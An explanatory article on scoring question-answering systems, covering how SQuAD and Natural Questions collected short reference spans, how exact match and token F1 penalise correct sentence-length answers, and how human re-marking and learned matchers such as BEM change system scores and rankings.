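# Extracted Spans and Human-Written Reference Answers in the Evaluation of Question Answering

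## How benchmarks score an answer against an extracted span

Question answering is a branch of natural language processing in which a computer system answers questions posed in everyday language. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, each consisting of a fixed set of questions, one or more correct answers to each question (the references), and a rule for scoring how well a system's answer matches the references. In reading comprehension, the system also receives a passage that should contain the answer. In open-domain question answering, it receives only the question and must find the answer in a large collection such as Wikipedia or in what it learned during training.

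Several of the best-known benchmarks store each reference answer as a span, a short string of words copied from a source document. This suits extractive systems, which answer by choosing the start and end of a string in a document. In *Towards Robust Evaluation*, a survey of 52 datasets, Srivastava and Memon (2024) contrast extractive systems with generative ones, which compose an answer word by word and need not copy anything. Chatbots are generative and tend to answer in sentences, which score badly against a two-word reference even when they are correct.

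Researchers have tried to fix span-based scoring in two ways. Some keep the old questions and have people or a language model grade the same answers again. Others replace the spans with reference answers that people write in one or more full sentences. Both approaches respond to how annotators collected the spans and how the scores are calculated.

### Where the spans come from

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) set the pattern for these benchmarks. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) hired Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to write questions about 23,215 paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. The recommended time was about four minutes per paragraph, in which a worker wrote up to five questions and highlighted the shortest span of text that answered each one. Workers earned $9 an hour, or about 12 cents per question and answer if they wrote five in the recommended time. They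 produced 107,785 question-answer pairs.

Scoring against a single reference is unreliable, so Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two more for each question in the development and test sets. Other workers saw the paragraph and the question and selected the shortest span that answered it. At the suggested pace of five questions in two minutes, each extra reference cost six cents. Spans could be any length, but the instruction to pick the shortest one kept most of them brief. About a fifth are dates or other numbers, and a third are names. Rajpurkar and colleagues say the format is attractive because spans are easier to evaluate than free-form answers.

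"SQuAD: 100,000+ Questions for Machine Comprehension of Text" measures human performance under its own scoring by treating one worker's answer as a system's output and the other workers' answers as the references. People matched a reference exactly on only 77.0% of the test questions, even though the workers answering each question copied from the same paragraph. Most of the misses weren't wrong answers but differences over where the span should begin or end, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

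*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues at Google, 2019) uses real Google search queries of eight words or more for which a Wikipedia page appeared among the top five results. A pool of around 50 annotators decided whether each question was a clear request for a fact, then marked the paragraph or table that answered it (the long answer) and the entity or entities within that paragraph or table that answered it briefly (the short answer). They could also mark yes or no, or no answer. Annotation took 80 seconds on average. The paper gives no rate of pay and sets no word limit on short answers.

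One annotator labeled each of the 307,373 training questions, and five labeled each of the 7,830 development questions and 7,842 test questions. Under the official rule, a system must give an answer if at least two of the five annotators found one, and must return nothing otherwise.

The Google team had 25 people mark the same small sample to learn how much annotators vary. The most common short answer to a question made up only 64% of the short answers given. For "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle", the team counted 11 distinct correct answers. Six people marked "to the lungs", four "the lungs" and four "lungs", while others chose more precise phrases like "through the semilunar pulmonary valve". Five decided that no short answer was suitable. The four researchers who had prepared the annotators' guidelines also checked a sample of the reference short answers and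 judged 16% of them wrong.

Most later work on generative systems uses a trimmed version of Natural Questions for open-domain question answering. Kenton Lee, Ming-Wei Chang and Kristina Toutanova made it for *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019). They removed the Wikipedia page, kept only the questions with short answers, and dropped every answer longer than five tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), reasoning that long answers tend to look like snippets rather than standard answers. That left 3,610 test questions.

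The trimmed version is also more lenient about lists. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), Adam Roberts, Colin Raffel and Noam Shazeer illustrate this with the question "Who are the members of the Beatles?" In the open version, "Ringo Starr" alone is a correct answer. Under their stricter variant, which closely follows the official scoring, a system has to give every name on at least one annotator's list.

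### Exact match and token F1

Nearly all evaluation on these datasets relies on two scores. Both begin with normalisation, which removes trivial differences between the answer and the extracted span. Hugging Face's copy of the official SQuAD program puts both strings in lower case, then removes punctuation, the words "a", "an" and "the", and extra spaces.

Exact match gives an answer a score of 1 if it is identical to a reference after normalisation, and 0 otherwise.

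Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let *n* be the number of words in the answer after normalisation, *g* the number in the reference, and *c* the number they have in common, counting repeats. Precision is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer:

P = c / n

R = c / g

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which sits closer to the lower one than an ordinary average would:

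F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2c / (g + n)

The second form follows by substitution. The numerator becomes 2c²/(gn), the denominator becomes c(g + n)/(gn), and the common factors cancel. Word order does not affect the score.

When a question has several references, the program scores the answer against each one and keeps the highest score. For the blood question, the answer "lungs" scores 0.67 against "to the lungs", but another annotator marked "lungs", so the final score is 1. The program then averages the scores over all the questions, counting any question the system skipped as 0.

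### The ceiling on a longer answer

Suppose an answer contains every word of the reference, and perhaps others. Then *c* equals *g*, and the formula becomes

F1 = 2g / (g + n)

An answer that contains the whole reference has *c* equal to *g*, the largest value *c* can take, so no answer of the same length can score higher. For a given reference, the score of such an answer depends only on its length, *n*.

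Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a typical case. The reference is "1995" and the system's answer is "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995". Exact match is 0. Normalisation deletes "the", which leaves seven words in the answer. Recall is 1 but precision is only 1/7, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (1 + 7) = 0.25.

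The ceiling drops quickly as the answer grows:

| Words in the reference | 5-word answer | 10-word answer | 20-word answer | 50-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

An answer can reach a token F1 of 0.5 only if it is at most three times as long as the reference. In the open version of Natural Questions, references have at most five tokens, so a 20-word sentence can score at most about 0.40, and much less when the reference is a year or a surname.

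A wrong answer can score well if it is short and shares words with the reference. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) discusses a SQuAD question about what, other than many sunny days, is typical of the weather in Southern California. The reference is "infrequent rain". The answer "rain" reverses the meaning, but it shares one word with the reference, so its F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67. A correct five-word answer, "Southern California gets infrequent rain", shares two words and scores lower, at 2 × 2 / (2 + 5) = 0.57.

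### Three ways to lose marks for a right answer

It is tempting to treat all the lost marks as one problem, but they have different causes and respond to different repairs.

The most familiar reason a correct answer scores low is that it expresses the reference's meaning in different words. Bulian and colleagues cite a question whose reference is "50–140 cm", where the answer "0.5–1.4 m" scores 0 because it shares no word with the reference. Even "Napoleon" scores 0 against "Napoleon's", because normalisation removes the apostrophe and leaves "napoleons". A human or machine marker that recognises the same meaning in other words would fix this.

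Sometimes the reference list is incomplete. Kamalloo and colleagues give the example of a question asking what the city of Beijing was previously known as. The reference is "Peking", but a system answered "Jicheng", which is also right because the city has had several names. A marker who only compares the two strings will not notice this. Accepting "Jicheng" requires either a longer list or a marker who knows the history or can look it up.

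In the Michael Jordan example, the answer contains the exact reference but loses marks for the extra words around it. More references would hardly help, unless they included every sentence a system might use to give the year. Any score that ignores the surrounding words would fix this, but it would also accept a rambling answer that gives the right year alongside three wrong ones.

Real answers often combine these faults. Asked why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species, one system replied with the city's location within the border region of several big floral regions. The reference is the single word "location", so F1 is only 0.14, although the answer is better than the reference because it adds detail the asker would want. Later re-marking of Natural Questions answers sorted the misses into finer categories, but different wording, missing references and extra words cover most of what matters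 for a system that writes in sentences.

Extra references help with wording and gaps, and Bulian and colleagues measured the effect on SQuAD. Luke, the top system on the SQuAD leaderboard when they wrote, has an F1 of 87.3 when each question has one reference and 95.0 when it has all of them (three on average, six at most). Luke's answers are the same in both cases, so the difference of almost eight points comes from the number of references. Collecting more references is expensive, and so is collecting human ratings, which Bulian and colleagues did instead.

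### Why the scores worked tolerably for extractive systems

Most of these problems are smaller for a system that copies its answer from the passage. It reads the same passage as the annotators and has to use the passage's words, so its wording can differ from theirs only where the passage states the same fact twice or phrases it in two ways. Gaps in the list of reference answers also matter less, because a single passage usually contains few correct answers. The system can still start or stop the span in a different place, but token F1 handles this well because a misplaced boundary adds or drops only a word or two.

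Extractive systems also keep their answers short, because they learn from the short spans that annotators chose, and their designers often set a length limit. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, for instance, limits answers to ten tokens. The scores are still too low, but if they are too low by a similar amount for every system, the ranking is roughly right, which is what most readers of a leaderboard want to know.

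Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019) tested F1 in *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation* and found it a reasonable metric for many span-based datasets, but not for all. Their counterexample is ROPES, a span dataset whose questions typically offer two choices. If a question asks whether tip A or tip B would leave a muscle smaller and the reference is "tip B", a system that wrongly answers "tip A" still gets about half credit or more, depending on how the scorer treats the letter "A".

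Exact match is unreliable for generative systems because they can word the same correct answer differently. If the extracted span is "1995" and one system replies "1995" while another gives the same year in a sentence, the first gets full marks and the second gets none. The difference in score reflects only style. The same problem affects retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches passages for a question and a language model composes an answer from them. The language model has the source text, as an extractive system does, but it can rephrase the text and add explanation.

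### Other measures

Benchmarks with written references need scores that can handle sentences, and two of these come from neighbouring fields. Chin-Yew Lin devised the *ROUGE* (2004) family of measures to compare a machine's summary with summaries by people. The variant used most in question answering, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the reference, precision is its length divided by the length of the answer, and the score combines the two. If it combines them as the balanced F1, the length ceiling above applies to ROUGE-L too, but the ceiling is higher when the reference is itself a sentence. For example, a 30-word answer that contains all of a 25-word reference could reach 0.91. Differences in wording become the problem instead, because two people seldom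 write the same 25 words.

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures precision, the share of the answer's short word sequences that also occur in the reference. BLEU-1 counts single words, while BLEU-4 counts sequences of one to four words. Because a one-word answer could have perfect precision, BLEU includes a brevity penalty, which lowers the score when the answer is shorter than the reference. The answer "rain" has perfect precision against "infrequent rain", but the standard penalty for an answer half as long as its reference cuts its BLEU-1 to 0.37.

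A model judge is a language model that grades answers. Kamalloo and colleagues gave theirs the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct. Such a judge can accept a paraphrase and may recognize Jicheng as a former name of Beijing. It can also make mistakes, possibly more often on some kinds of answer than on others, so researchers compare its judgments with human ones.

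Long answers are hard to mark simply right or wrong, so many studies compare two answers and record which is better. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the marker prefers one system's answer. *LFQA-E* (2024), a study of how to evaluate long answers, had annotators compare two responses with a reference and choose the more informative and complete one, or declare a tie. The win rate depends on how ties are counted. A system with 45 wins, 25 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of 45% if ties count as comparisons but not as wins, 57.5% if each tie counts as half a win, and 60% if ties are excluded.

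Rank correlation measures how far two orderings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Spearman's version correlates the rank numbers. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of items that the two orderings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Twelve systems make 66 pairs, so if an automatic score and human marking disagree on the order of 11 of them, tau is (55 − 11)/66, or 0.67. Chen and colleagues correlate scores with human ratings answer by answer, while Kamalloo and colleagues compare rankings of whole systems. A score can agree well with human judgment at one level and poorly at the other.

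Human markers disagree as well, and Cohen's kappa measures how well two of them agree beyond what luck would produce. If *p* is the share of cases on which they agree and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Raw agreement can overstate how reliable two markers are. If each marks 80% of answers correct, chance alone would make them agree on 68%, so agreeing on 90% gives a kappa of only 0.69. The annotators in *LFQA-E* reached a kappa of about 0.65, even though each had to match 90% of a set of pre-marked examples before starting.

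## SQuAD answers judged by people for equivalence

Bulian and colleagues asked people whether SQuAD answers that exact match had marked wrong were as good as the reference answers. Their 23,260 ratings measure how much credit systems lose under exact match even when every answer is a short string copied from the passage.

### A definition that lets an answer beat the reference

Two phrases are equivalent in the ordinary sense if either can stand in for the other. The definition that Bulian and colleagues use runs in one direction only. Given a question and its passage, a candidate is a good answer in place of the reference if

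1. it contains at least all the relevant information in the reference, and
2. it adds nothing misleading and no excessive superfluous information.

A candidate can therefore improve on the reference by adding a useful detail or dropping a distracting one. The long answer about Warsaw's flora passes against the reference "location", but "location" would fail if the long answer were the reference. Token F1 is symmetric, so it gives the same score in both cases.

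Raters saw the question, the Wikipedia passage, the reference and the candidate, and answered up to four yes-or-no questions:

1. Is the candidate a completely different answer?
2. Would it convey at least the same information to the person asking, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous?
3. Does it remove important information?
4. Does it add misleading or excessive superfluous information?

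Raters stopped once they answered yes to either of the first two questions. A candidate counted as equivalent only if the rater answered no to the first and yes to the second. The last two questions recorded what was wrong with the candidate. An early version of the task asked only whether the second answer could replace the first. Raters often found the details confusing, so the team wrote the criteria into the question and left out the word "equivalent".

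### The candidates and the raters

To collect training data, the team split SQuAD's training questions at random into five parts and trained five copies of the language model Albert, leaving out a different part each time. Each copy answered the questions it had not seen. This produced 9,090 answers that differed from the reference, and each received one rating.

The other 14,170 ratings concern three systems' answers to SQuAD's development questions. The systems were Luke, XLNet and the older BiDAF, which ranked first, second and 52nd on the leaderboard. The team discarded every answer that matched any reference and paired each remaining answer with all the references for its question, which gave 8,565 pairs.

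When several people rated the same pair, they were unanimous more than 88% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but allows the number of raters to vary, was 0.84, above the customary threshold of 0.8. However, most development pairs (6,062) were rated by only one person each, because the team collected repeat ratings mainly for XLNet.

Overall, raters judged 55% of the non-matching pairs equivalent. The rate was 69.9% for the training answers and a little over 45% for the development answers, which had failed to match any of up to six references.

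### How far the scores fall short

Each system's human score counts both the exact matches and the answers that raters accepted. The exact match column uses all the references.

| System | Answers matching no reference | Share of these judged equivalent | Exact match | F1, one reference | F1, all references | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 3,000 | 40% | 71.62 | 73.31 | 80.79 | 83.25 |
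| XLNet | 1,205 | 66% | 88.60 | 86.63 | 94.15 | 96.67 |
| Luke | 1,082 | 67% | 89.76 | 87.30 | 94.99 | 96.76 |

Exact match scores are lower than human judgment by 11.6 points for BiDAF, 8.1 for XLNet and 7.0 for Luke. But people accepted a larger share of the better systems' apparent errors, about two-thirds for Luke compared with two-fifths for BiDAF. The three systems rank in the same order under human judgment, but Luke's lead over XLNet shrinks from 1.16 points to 0.09, which is well inside the margin of error.

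F1 comes much closer with enough references. For all three systems, it falls 9.5 to 10 points short with one reference but only 1.8 to 2.5 points short with all the references. Some of that closeness is probably luck, because F1 gives partial credit to wrong answers and withholds credit from right ones, and these errors partly cancel in an average over thousands of questions.

Taking extra references from a database costs less than having people write them. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, looked up each SQuAD and Natural Questions reference in Freebase, a public database of facts, and added every alias listed there. For "Sun Life Stadium", they added "Joe Robbie Stadium" and "Pro Player Stadium". The average SQuAD question went from one reference to 5.6, but exact match rose only from 18.9 to 19.6. (These scores are low because the system had to find the passage itself.)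 Exact match rose 1.5 points on Natural Questions and 4.8 points on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions whose answers are nearly all names. The TriviaQA aliases came from Wikipedia.

Of 50 SQuAD answers that changed from wrong to right when aliases were added, Si and colleagues judged 47 correct. Aliases help little on SQuAD because many of its answers aren't names. For example, an alias database wouldn't match "He never graduated from the university" to the reference "no", although a reader can see that the two agree.

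### Why F1 is not a measure of degree

The ratings do not support reading F1 as a grade, with an answer that scores 0.6 being twice as good as one that scores 0.3. Bulian and colleagues found a sizeable share of equivalent answers in every band of F1 above zero. Elsewhere in the paper they make two stronger claims, that the ratio of good to bad answers is similar across the bands and that almost all answers above zero are equivalent. Those two claims do not fit together well, and the safest is the milder one, that every band above zero contains a sizeable share of equivalent answers.

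A wrong answer can get a high F1 score. "P is not equal to NP" shares five of its six words with the reference "NP is not equal to co-NP" and scores 0.83, but it states a different proposition. "June" scores 0.67 against "every June", though the meaning is different. An informative answer can also score low. When the question is what a Turing machine emulated in the most basic sense, the answer "a very robust and flexible simplification of a computer" scores only 0.25 against the reference "a computer", though it tells the reader more.

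F1 matches the raters' judgments best when the threshold for counting an answer as correct is low. Counting answers with an F1 above 0.5 as correct agrees with the raters on 76% of the test pairs. A threshold of 0.2, chosen on the training data, raises agreement to about 83%.

F1 also ignores the question. When asked what types of teachers are retiring the most, a system answered "secondary school", and the reference was "secondary school teachers". These answers are equivalent because the question already supplies the word "teachers", but they might mean different things in response to another question. Adding aliases of the reference answer can fail for the same reason. One SQuAD question asks for Everton football club's semi-official nickname. The reference is "the people's club", and its Freebase aliases include "Everton F. C.", which doesn't answer the question.

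Some answers can be judged only by reading the passage. When asked who Nikola Tesla thought would run the world of the future, one system answered "Queen Bees", while the reference answer is "women". The two answers share no words, but according to the passage, Tesla used "Queen Bees" as a metaphor for women. Bulian and colleagues inspected 100 random examples and found that only 2 to 3% needed a close look at the passage.

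### BEM, a classifier trained on the ratings

Human ratings are too slow and expensive to collect for every new system, so the team used theirs to train a classifier that predicts the raters' verdicts. They started from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and trained it further on the 9,090 training pairs. This took less than five minutes on specialised hardware. They called the classifier BEM, for BERT matching.

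With only the two answers as input, the classifier agreed with the raters on 89.3% of XLNet's pairs. Adding the question raised this to 90.7%, which fits the teachers example. Adding the passage lowered it to 89.5%, perhaps because few training examples depended on the passage and the rest of its text was noise. BEM therefore takes the question and the two answers as input.

BEM agreed with the raters on 89.7% of the test pairs, well above F1 even with the lower cut-off. A symmetrised version agreed on only 84.6%, which suggests that the direction of the comparison matters. BEM scored BiDAF at 84.60, XLNet at 96.00 and Luke at 97.03, all within 1.4 points of the human figures. Going from one reference to all of them adds about four points to a BEM score and seven and a half to F1, so BEM depends less on the number of references. But BEM puts Luke one point ahead of XLNet, while the raters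 had them level.

Bulian and colleagues also showed that rejecting equivalent answers affects applications that return a set of answers, made large enough to contain a correct one with a chosen probability. If good answers near the top of the system's list are marked wrong, the set has to include more answers from further down. With Luke's predictions and a target of 90%, the average set held 11.3 answers when only SQuAD's references counted as correct, and 4.3 when the answers that raters had accepted also counted. Using BEM's verdicts instead of the raters' worked just as well.

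### When two answers share no words

Earlier, Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, had asked the simpler question of whether two answers mean the same thing. They paired reference answers that different annotators had given to the same SQuAD question, choosing 942 pairs so that 566 had no word in common. Two of the researchers labelled each pair as dissimilar, approximately similar or equivalent, and a third broke ties.

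Their automatic measure, semantic answer similarity (SAS), feeds both answers together, without the question, into a language model trained to rate how alike two sentences are. The table gives the correlation of several scores with the human labels, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect linear one. BERTScore compares the words of two texts using a language model's numerical representations of them, and the version here had extra training on sentence similarity.

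| Score | SQuAD, F1 = 0 | SQuAD, F1 above 0 | Open Natural Questions, F1 = 0 | Open Natural Questions, F1 above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| BERTScore, trained | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| SAS | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Second person | 0.61 | 0.68 | – | – |

F1 can't distinguish good answers from bad ones when no words overlap, because it is 0 for both. On those SQuAD pairs, SAS agrees with human judgments almost as well as two people agree with each other. It does much worse on the open version of Natural Questions, where each pair consists of a system's answer and the reference answer, and 3,118 of the 3,658 pairs share no words.

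Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022), in *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*, reanalysed the same data and objected to the correlation measure because three ordered labels are not a continuous scale. With Spearman's rank correlation, the trained BERTScore does slightly better than SAS on the SQuAD pairs without shared words, 0.39 to 0.36. SAS still does better on pairs that share some words. The reanalysis also showed that SAS handled names and numbers badly. It scored "11" against "eleven" at 0.09 and "eleven" against "11" at 0.89, although the order should make no difference.

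After removing duplicates, Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus counted 57% of the SQuAD pairs as dissimilar, even though both answers in each pair came from people reading the same passage. Some of those annotators were surely wrong, but others had probably found a second correct answer. Any rater or classifier that checks only whether an answer means the same as the reference would reject a second correct answer like that, so even the human scores above may be a little low.

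### Beyond SQuAD

BEM was trained only on SQuAD answers, and the evidence on how well it works on other datasets is mixed. Bulian and colleagues sampled 300 non-matching answers from an extractive system on the open version of Natural Questions and agreed with BEM on 87% of them. BEM did worse in *CFMatch*, where Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) had the generative model Flan-T5 XL answer 1,688 questions from ROPES, a dataset of two-way choices on which F1 also struggles. BEM's judgments differed from their own marking on 702 answers (42%), compared with 102 for exact match and between 51 and 303 for F1, depending on the cut-off. BEM had accepted "more" for "less" and "Wednesday" for "Thursday", pairs that language models represent similarly but that are opposite or mutually exclusive as answers.

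Two-way choices are an unusually hard test of that weakness. The same group reported steadier results in *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024), where a matcher of BEM's type agreed with people at fairly similar rates across datasets ranging from factual to biomedical questions. The matcher still confused short pairs such as "left" and "right" or "king" and "queen".

Results are similar for more recent models. Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, collected human verdicts on 3,000 answers that five language models gave to questions from five datasets. BEM agreed with people on 82% of them. It did best on SQuAD, which Balamurali and Cheng attribute to BEM's training data. The human verdicts on SQuAD also varied little, so a grader that accepted nearly every answer would have scored well there too.

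### Short candidates only

Bulian and colleagues gave raters only spans from extractive systems. The seven to twelve points lost under exact match therefore come from differences in boundaries, wording and small additions, not from systems writing full-sentence answers. The team warned that BEM might not suit generative answers. In a small experiment, BEM generally accepted answers with extra detail, such as a middle name or a more precise date, even though the passage might not support the detail and the model might have made it up.

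When a judge gives generative models credit for equivalent answers on SQuAD, the rise in their scores depends on what the judge counts as equivalent. In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions the passage does not answer. About half of the 10,000 were of this kind. A model judge then marked the answers that failed exact match. Its first rubric was symmetric: it gave full marks only if the answer and the reference meant the same in both directions, and it deducted marks for meaningful additions. Gemini led on exact match, 86.66 to 85.21, but Claude led after the judge gave credit for meaning, 92.81 to 91.67.

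Under that rubric, only 36% of Claude's non-matching answers to answerable questions scored 0.95 or more out of 1 for closeness to the reference. The same judge then marked those answers against the passage, without seeing the references, and 95% reached that score. Sekharan and colleagues did not have people check either set of marks.

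## Natural Questions answers re-marked by people in 2020 and 2023

SQuAD raters could settle most doubts by reading the passage. Open-domain questions come without one, so a marker has to look up the facts and sometimes guess what the person asking had in mind. Researchers re-marked Natural Questions answers in this way in 2020 and again in 2023. The systems they tested are now long out of date. Language models that reply in sentences arrived between the two dates, and exact match underestimated their accuracy far more than it had underestimated earlier systems'.

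### The EfficientQA contest

EfficientQA was a 2020 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Entrants built open-domain question answering systems in four tracks. One track had no limit on the disk space used by a system and its knowledge, two had limits of 6 GiB and 500 MiB, and the last was for the smallest system to reach 25% accuracy. Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021) report 39 submissions from 18 teams in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*.

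The organisers made a new test set in early 2019 using the Natural Questions procedure, with reference answers from five annotators for each question. The leaderboard ranked systems by how often their answers exactly matched any of these references. Because five spans often leave out correct answers, the organisers then had three people rate each of the leading systems' answers.

A rater first worked out what the question meant, searching the web if necessary. Next came a decision on whether the question was ambiguous, meaning that its answer could depend on when or where someone asked it, or on an unstated intention. Finally the rater gave the answer one of three labels:

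- definitely correct, if it was right on the usual reading of the question;
- possibly correct, if it could be right on some reading;
- definitely incorrect.

An answer counted as definitely correct if at least two raters chose that label. It counted as possibly correct if at least two chose either "definitely correct" or "possibly correct", so the second score includes every answer in the first. Some questions have answers that change, such as who won the last season of a television contest. Raters assumed that someone could have asked these at any time since the web began, and used "possibly correct" for answers that had been right at some point.

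| Track | System | Exact match | Definitely correct | Possibly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | MS UnitedQA | 54.00 | 65.80 | 78.12 |
| No limit | FB Hybrid | 53.89 | 67.38 | 79.88 |
| 6 GiB | FB system | 53.33 | 65.18 | 76.09 |
| 6 GiB | Ousia-Tohoku Soseki | 50.17 | 62.01 | 73.83 |
| 6 GiB | BUT R2-D2 | 47.28 | 58.96 | 70.33 |
| 500 MiB | UCLNLP-FB system | 33.44 | 39.40 | 47.37 |
| 500 MiB | NAVER RDR | 32.06 | 42.23 | 54.95 |
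| Smallest | UCLNLP-FB system (29M) | 26.78 | 32.45 | 41.21 |

Even on the stricter label, every system gained between 5.7 and 13.5 points. The paper reports these gains as relative increases, so it gives MS UnitedQA's 11.8-point gain as 21.9%. Of the predictions that matched no reference, raters judged 13% definitely correct and 17% possibly correct, which add up to the 30% in the paper's conclusion.

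### Two reversals

The re-marking changed the order of two pairs of systems. Microsoft's MS UnitedQA led Facebook's FB Hybrid by 0.11 points under exact match, but people put FB Hybrid ahead by 1.58. In the 500 MiB track, the UCLNLP-FB system, built by University College London and Facebook, won by exact match, 1.38 points ahead of NAVER RDR. People put NAVER RDR first, by 2.83 points on the stricter label and 7.58 on the looser one.

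MS UnitedQA and FB Hybrid had almost the same exact-match score, so a small change could reverse their order. The gap between NAVER RDR and the UCLNLP-FB system in the smaller track likely comes from how they work. NAVER RDR finds a passage and extracts a span from it. The UCLNLP-FB system stores 2.3 million machine-generated question-answer pairs along with the Natural Questions data, finds the stored question most like the new one, and returns its answer. When Min and colleagues examined 50 of its errors, 47 came from retrieving the wrong question. An answer to a different question is seldom a rewording of the right answer, so human raters found fewer correct answers among those that exact match had rejected.

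Min and colleagues conclude that human judgment may reorder systems when their exact match scores differ by about a point or less. The contest could hardly have shown a larger reordering, because the organisers used exact match scores to choose which systems to re-mark. A system that gave correct answers in an unusual form would have dropped out before anyone read its answers. Entrants also had a strong incentive to imitate the short style of the references, so the contest offers little evidence about answers in full sentences.

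### What the raters accepted, and where they disagreed

To find out why correct answers had failed to match, Min and colleagues analysed 50 questions with answers that raters had called definitely correct and 50 with answers rated possibly correct. In the definitely correct sample, 60% of the questions involved an answer that meant the same as the reference, such as "around 930 BCE" for "about 930 BCE". In 20%, the question referred to a person or event in an ambiguous way. One asks about the gold woman in the film *Guardians of the Galaxy 2*, where the reference names the character and a system named the actress. Another 14% involved a different level of detail, for example "October 1982" where the references are "1982" and "7 October 1982". (One question could fall into several categories.)

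The possibly correct sample is more mixed. In only 22% of cases did the answer have the same meaning as the reference in different words. In 20%, it was unclear what kind of answer was expected. For example, when asked when the cartoon character Naruto found out about Jiraiya's death, a system gave the broadcast date, while the reference is the episode title. In another 18%, the answer depends on when the question is asked. Min and colleagues judged up to 18% of the sample to be closer to wrong than right, including "Fort Hood" as the largest US military base by population. That claim was on English Wikipedia at the time, and a team of human quiz players gave the same wrong answer in a live match against the systems.

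Raters agreed fairly well on whether an answer was definitely correct, with two of them giving the same verdict 85.7% of the time (kappa 0.71). The kappa for "possibly correct" was 0.53, so Min and colleagues use "definitely correct" as their main measure.

Agreement was much worse on whether a question was ambiguous. Two raters agreed 61.3% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.23. Raters who agreed that a question was ambiguous could still label the same answer differently. "Who has the most Super Bowl rings" could refer to a person (coaches included), a player or a team. All three raters called it ambiguous, but gave three different labels to "Pittsburgh Steelers", the correct answer if the question is about teams. Two of the three rated "Tom Brady" definitely correct, although two coaches have more rings.

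This disagreement could have undermined the new ranking, so Min and colleagues repeated the comparison on clearer questions. They kept those for which at least three of the five original annotators had found a short answer and no rater had seen any ambiguity, which left 51.5% of the set. FB Hybrid's share of definitely correct answers rose to 82.65%, still ahead of MS UnitedQA's 78.24%. NAVER RDR's lead over the UCLNLP-FB system grew to 7.65 points. Both reversals therefore remain when ambiguous questions are removed. The paper says that the overall ranking does not change, which is nearly true, although the FB system from the 6 GiB track moves narrowly ahead of MS UnitedQA.

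The live match used another standard. Its organisers avoided very ambiguous questions, and a human judge researched each answer, as in a serious quiz. The judge could accept "to pass away" as the meaning of crossing the rainbow bridge, although the only reference answer was "heaven".

### Twelve systems and 301 questions

In 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues examined how exact match handles answers from large language models. They drew 301 questions at random from the open version of Natural Questions and collected 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems. Ten of the systems search Wikipedia and answer from what they find. Most of these use Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) or a similar model. FiD is a generative model that composes a short answer from many passages.

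The other two entries are versions of InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that answered from memory. The zero-shot version received no worked examples, while the few-shot version received 64 question-answer pairs from the Natural Questions training set before each question. These pairs showed the model how short the expected answers were.

Two annotators judged whether each answer was correct. They saw the question and the answer but not the system's name, and could use a search engine. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), mostly to questions that were ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date. A third annotator settled the disagreements. Agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.73.

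The table gives the resulting accuracy, along with exact match, token F1 and the scores from two automatic markers, BEM (the classifier by Bulian and colleagues) and InstructGPT itself.

| System | Exact match | F1 | BEM | InstructGPT judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 | 50.5 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 61.2 | 65.8 | 70.4 | 73.1 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 73.1 |
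| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 27.5 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 63.8 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| RocketQAv2 & FiD | 49.8 | 58.7 | 62.5 | 66.1 | 70.1 |
| GAR+ & FiD | 50.8 | 59.7 | 63.1 | 67.1 | 69.4 |
| EviGen | 51.8 | 59.5 | 62.1 | 64.8 | 67.1 |
| Contriever & FiD | 46.5 | 55.9 | 60.8 | 63.1 | 66.5 |
| ANCE+ & FiD | 48.2 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 65.8 |
| FiD | 47.8 | 55.4 | 58.1 | 61.5 | 64.8 |
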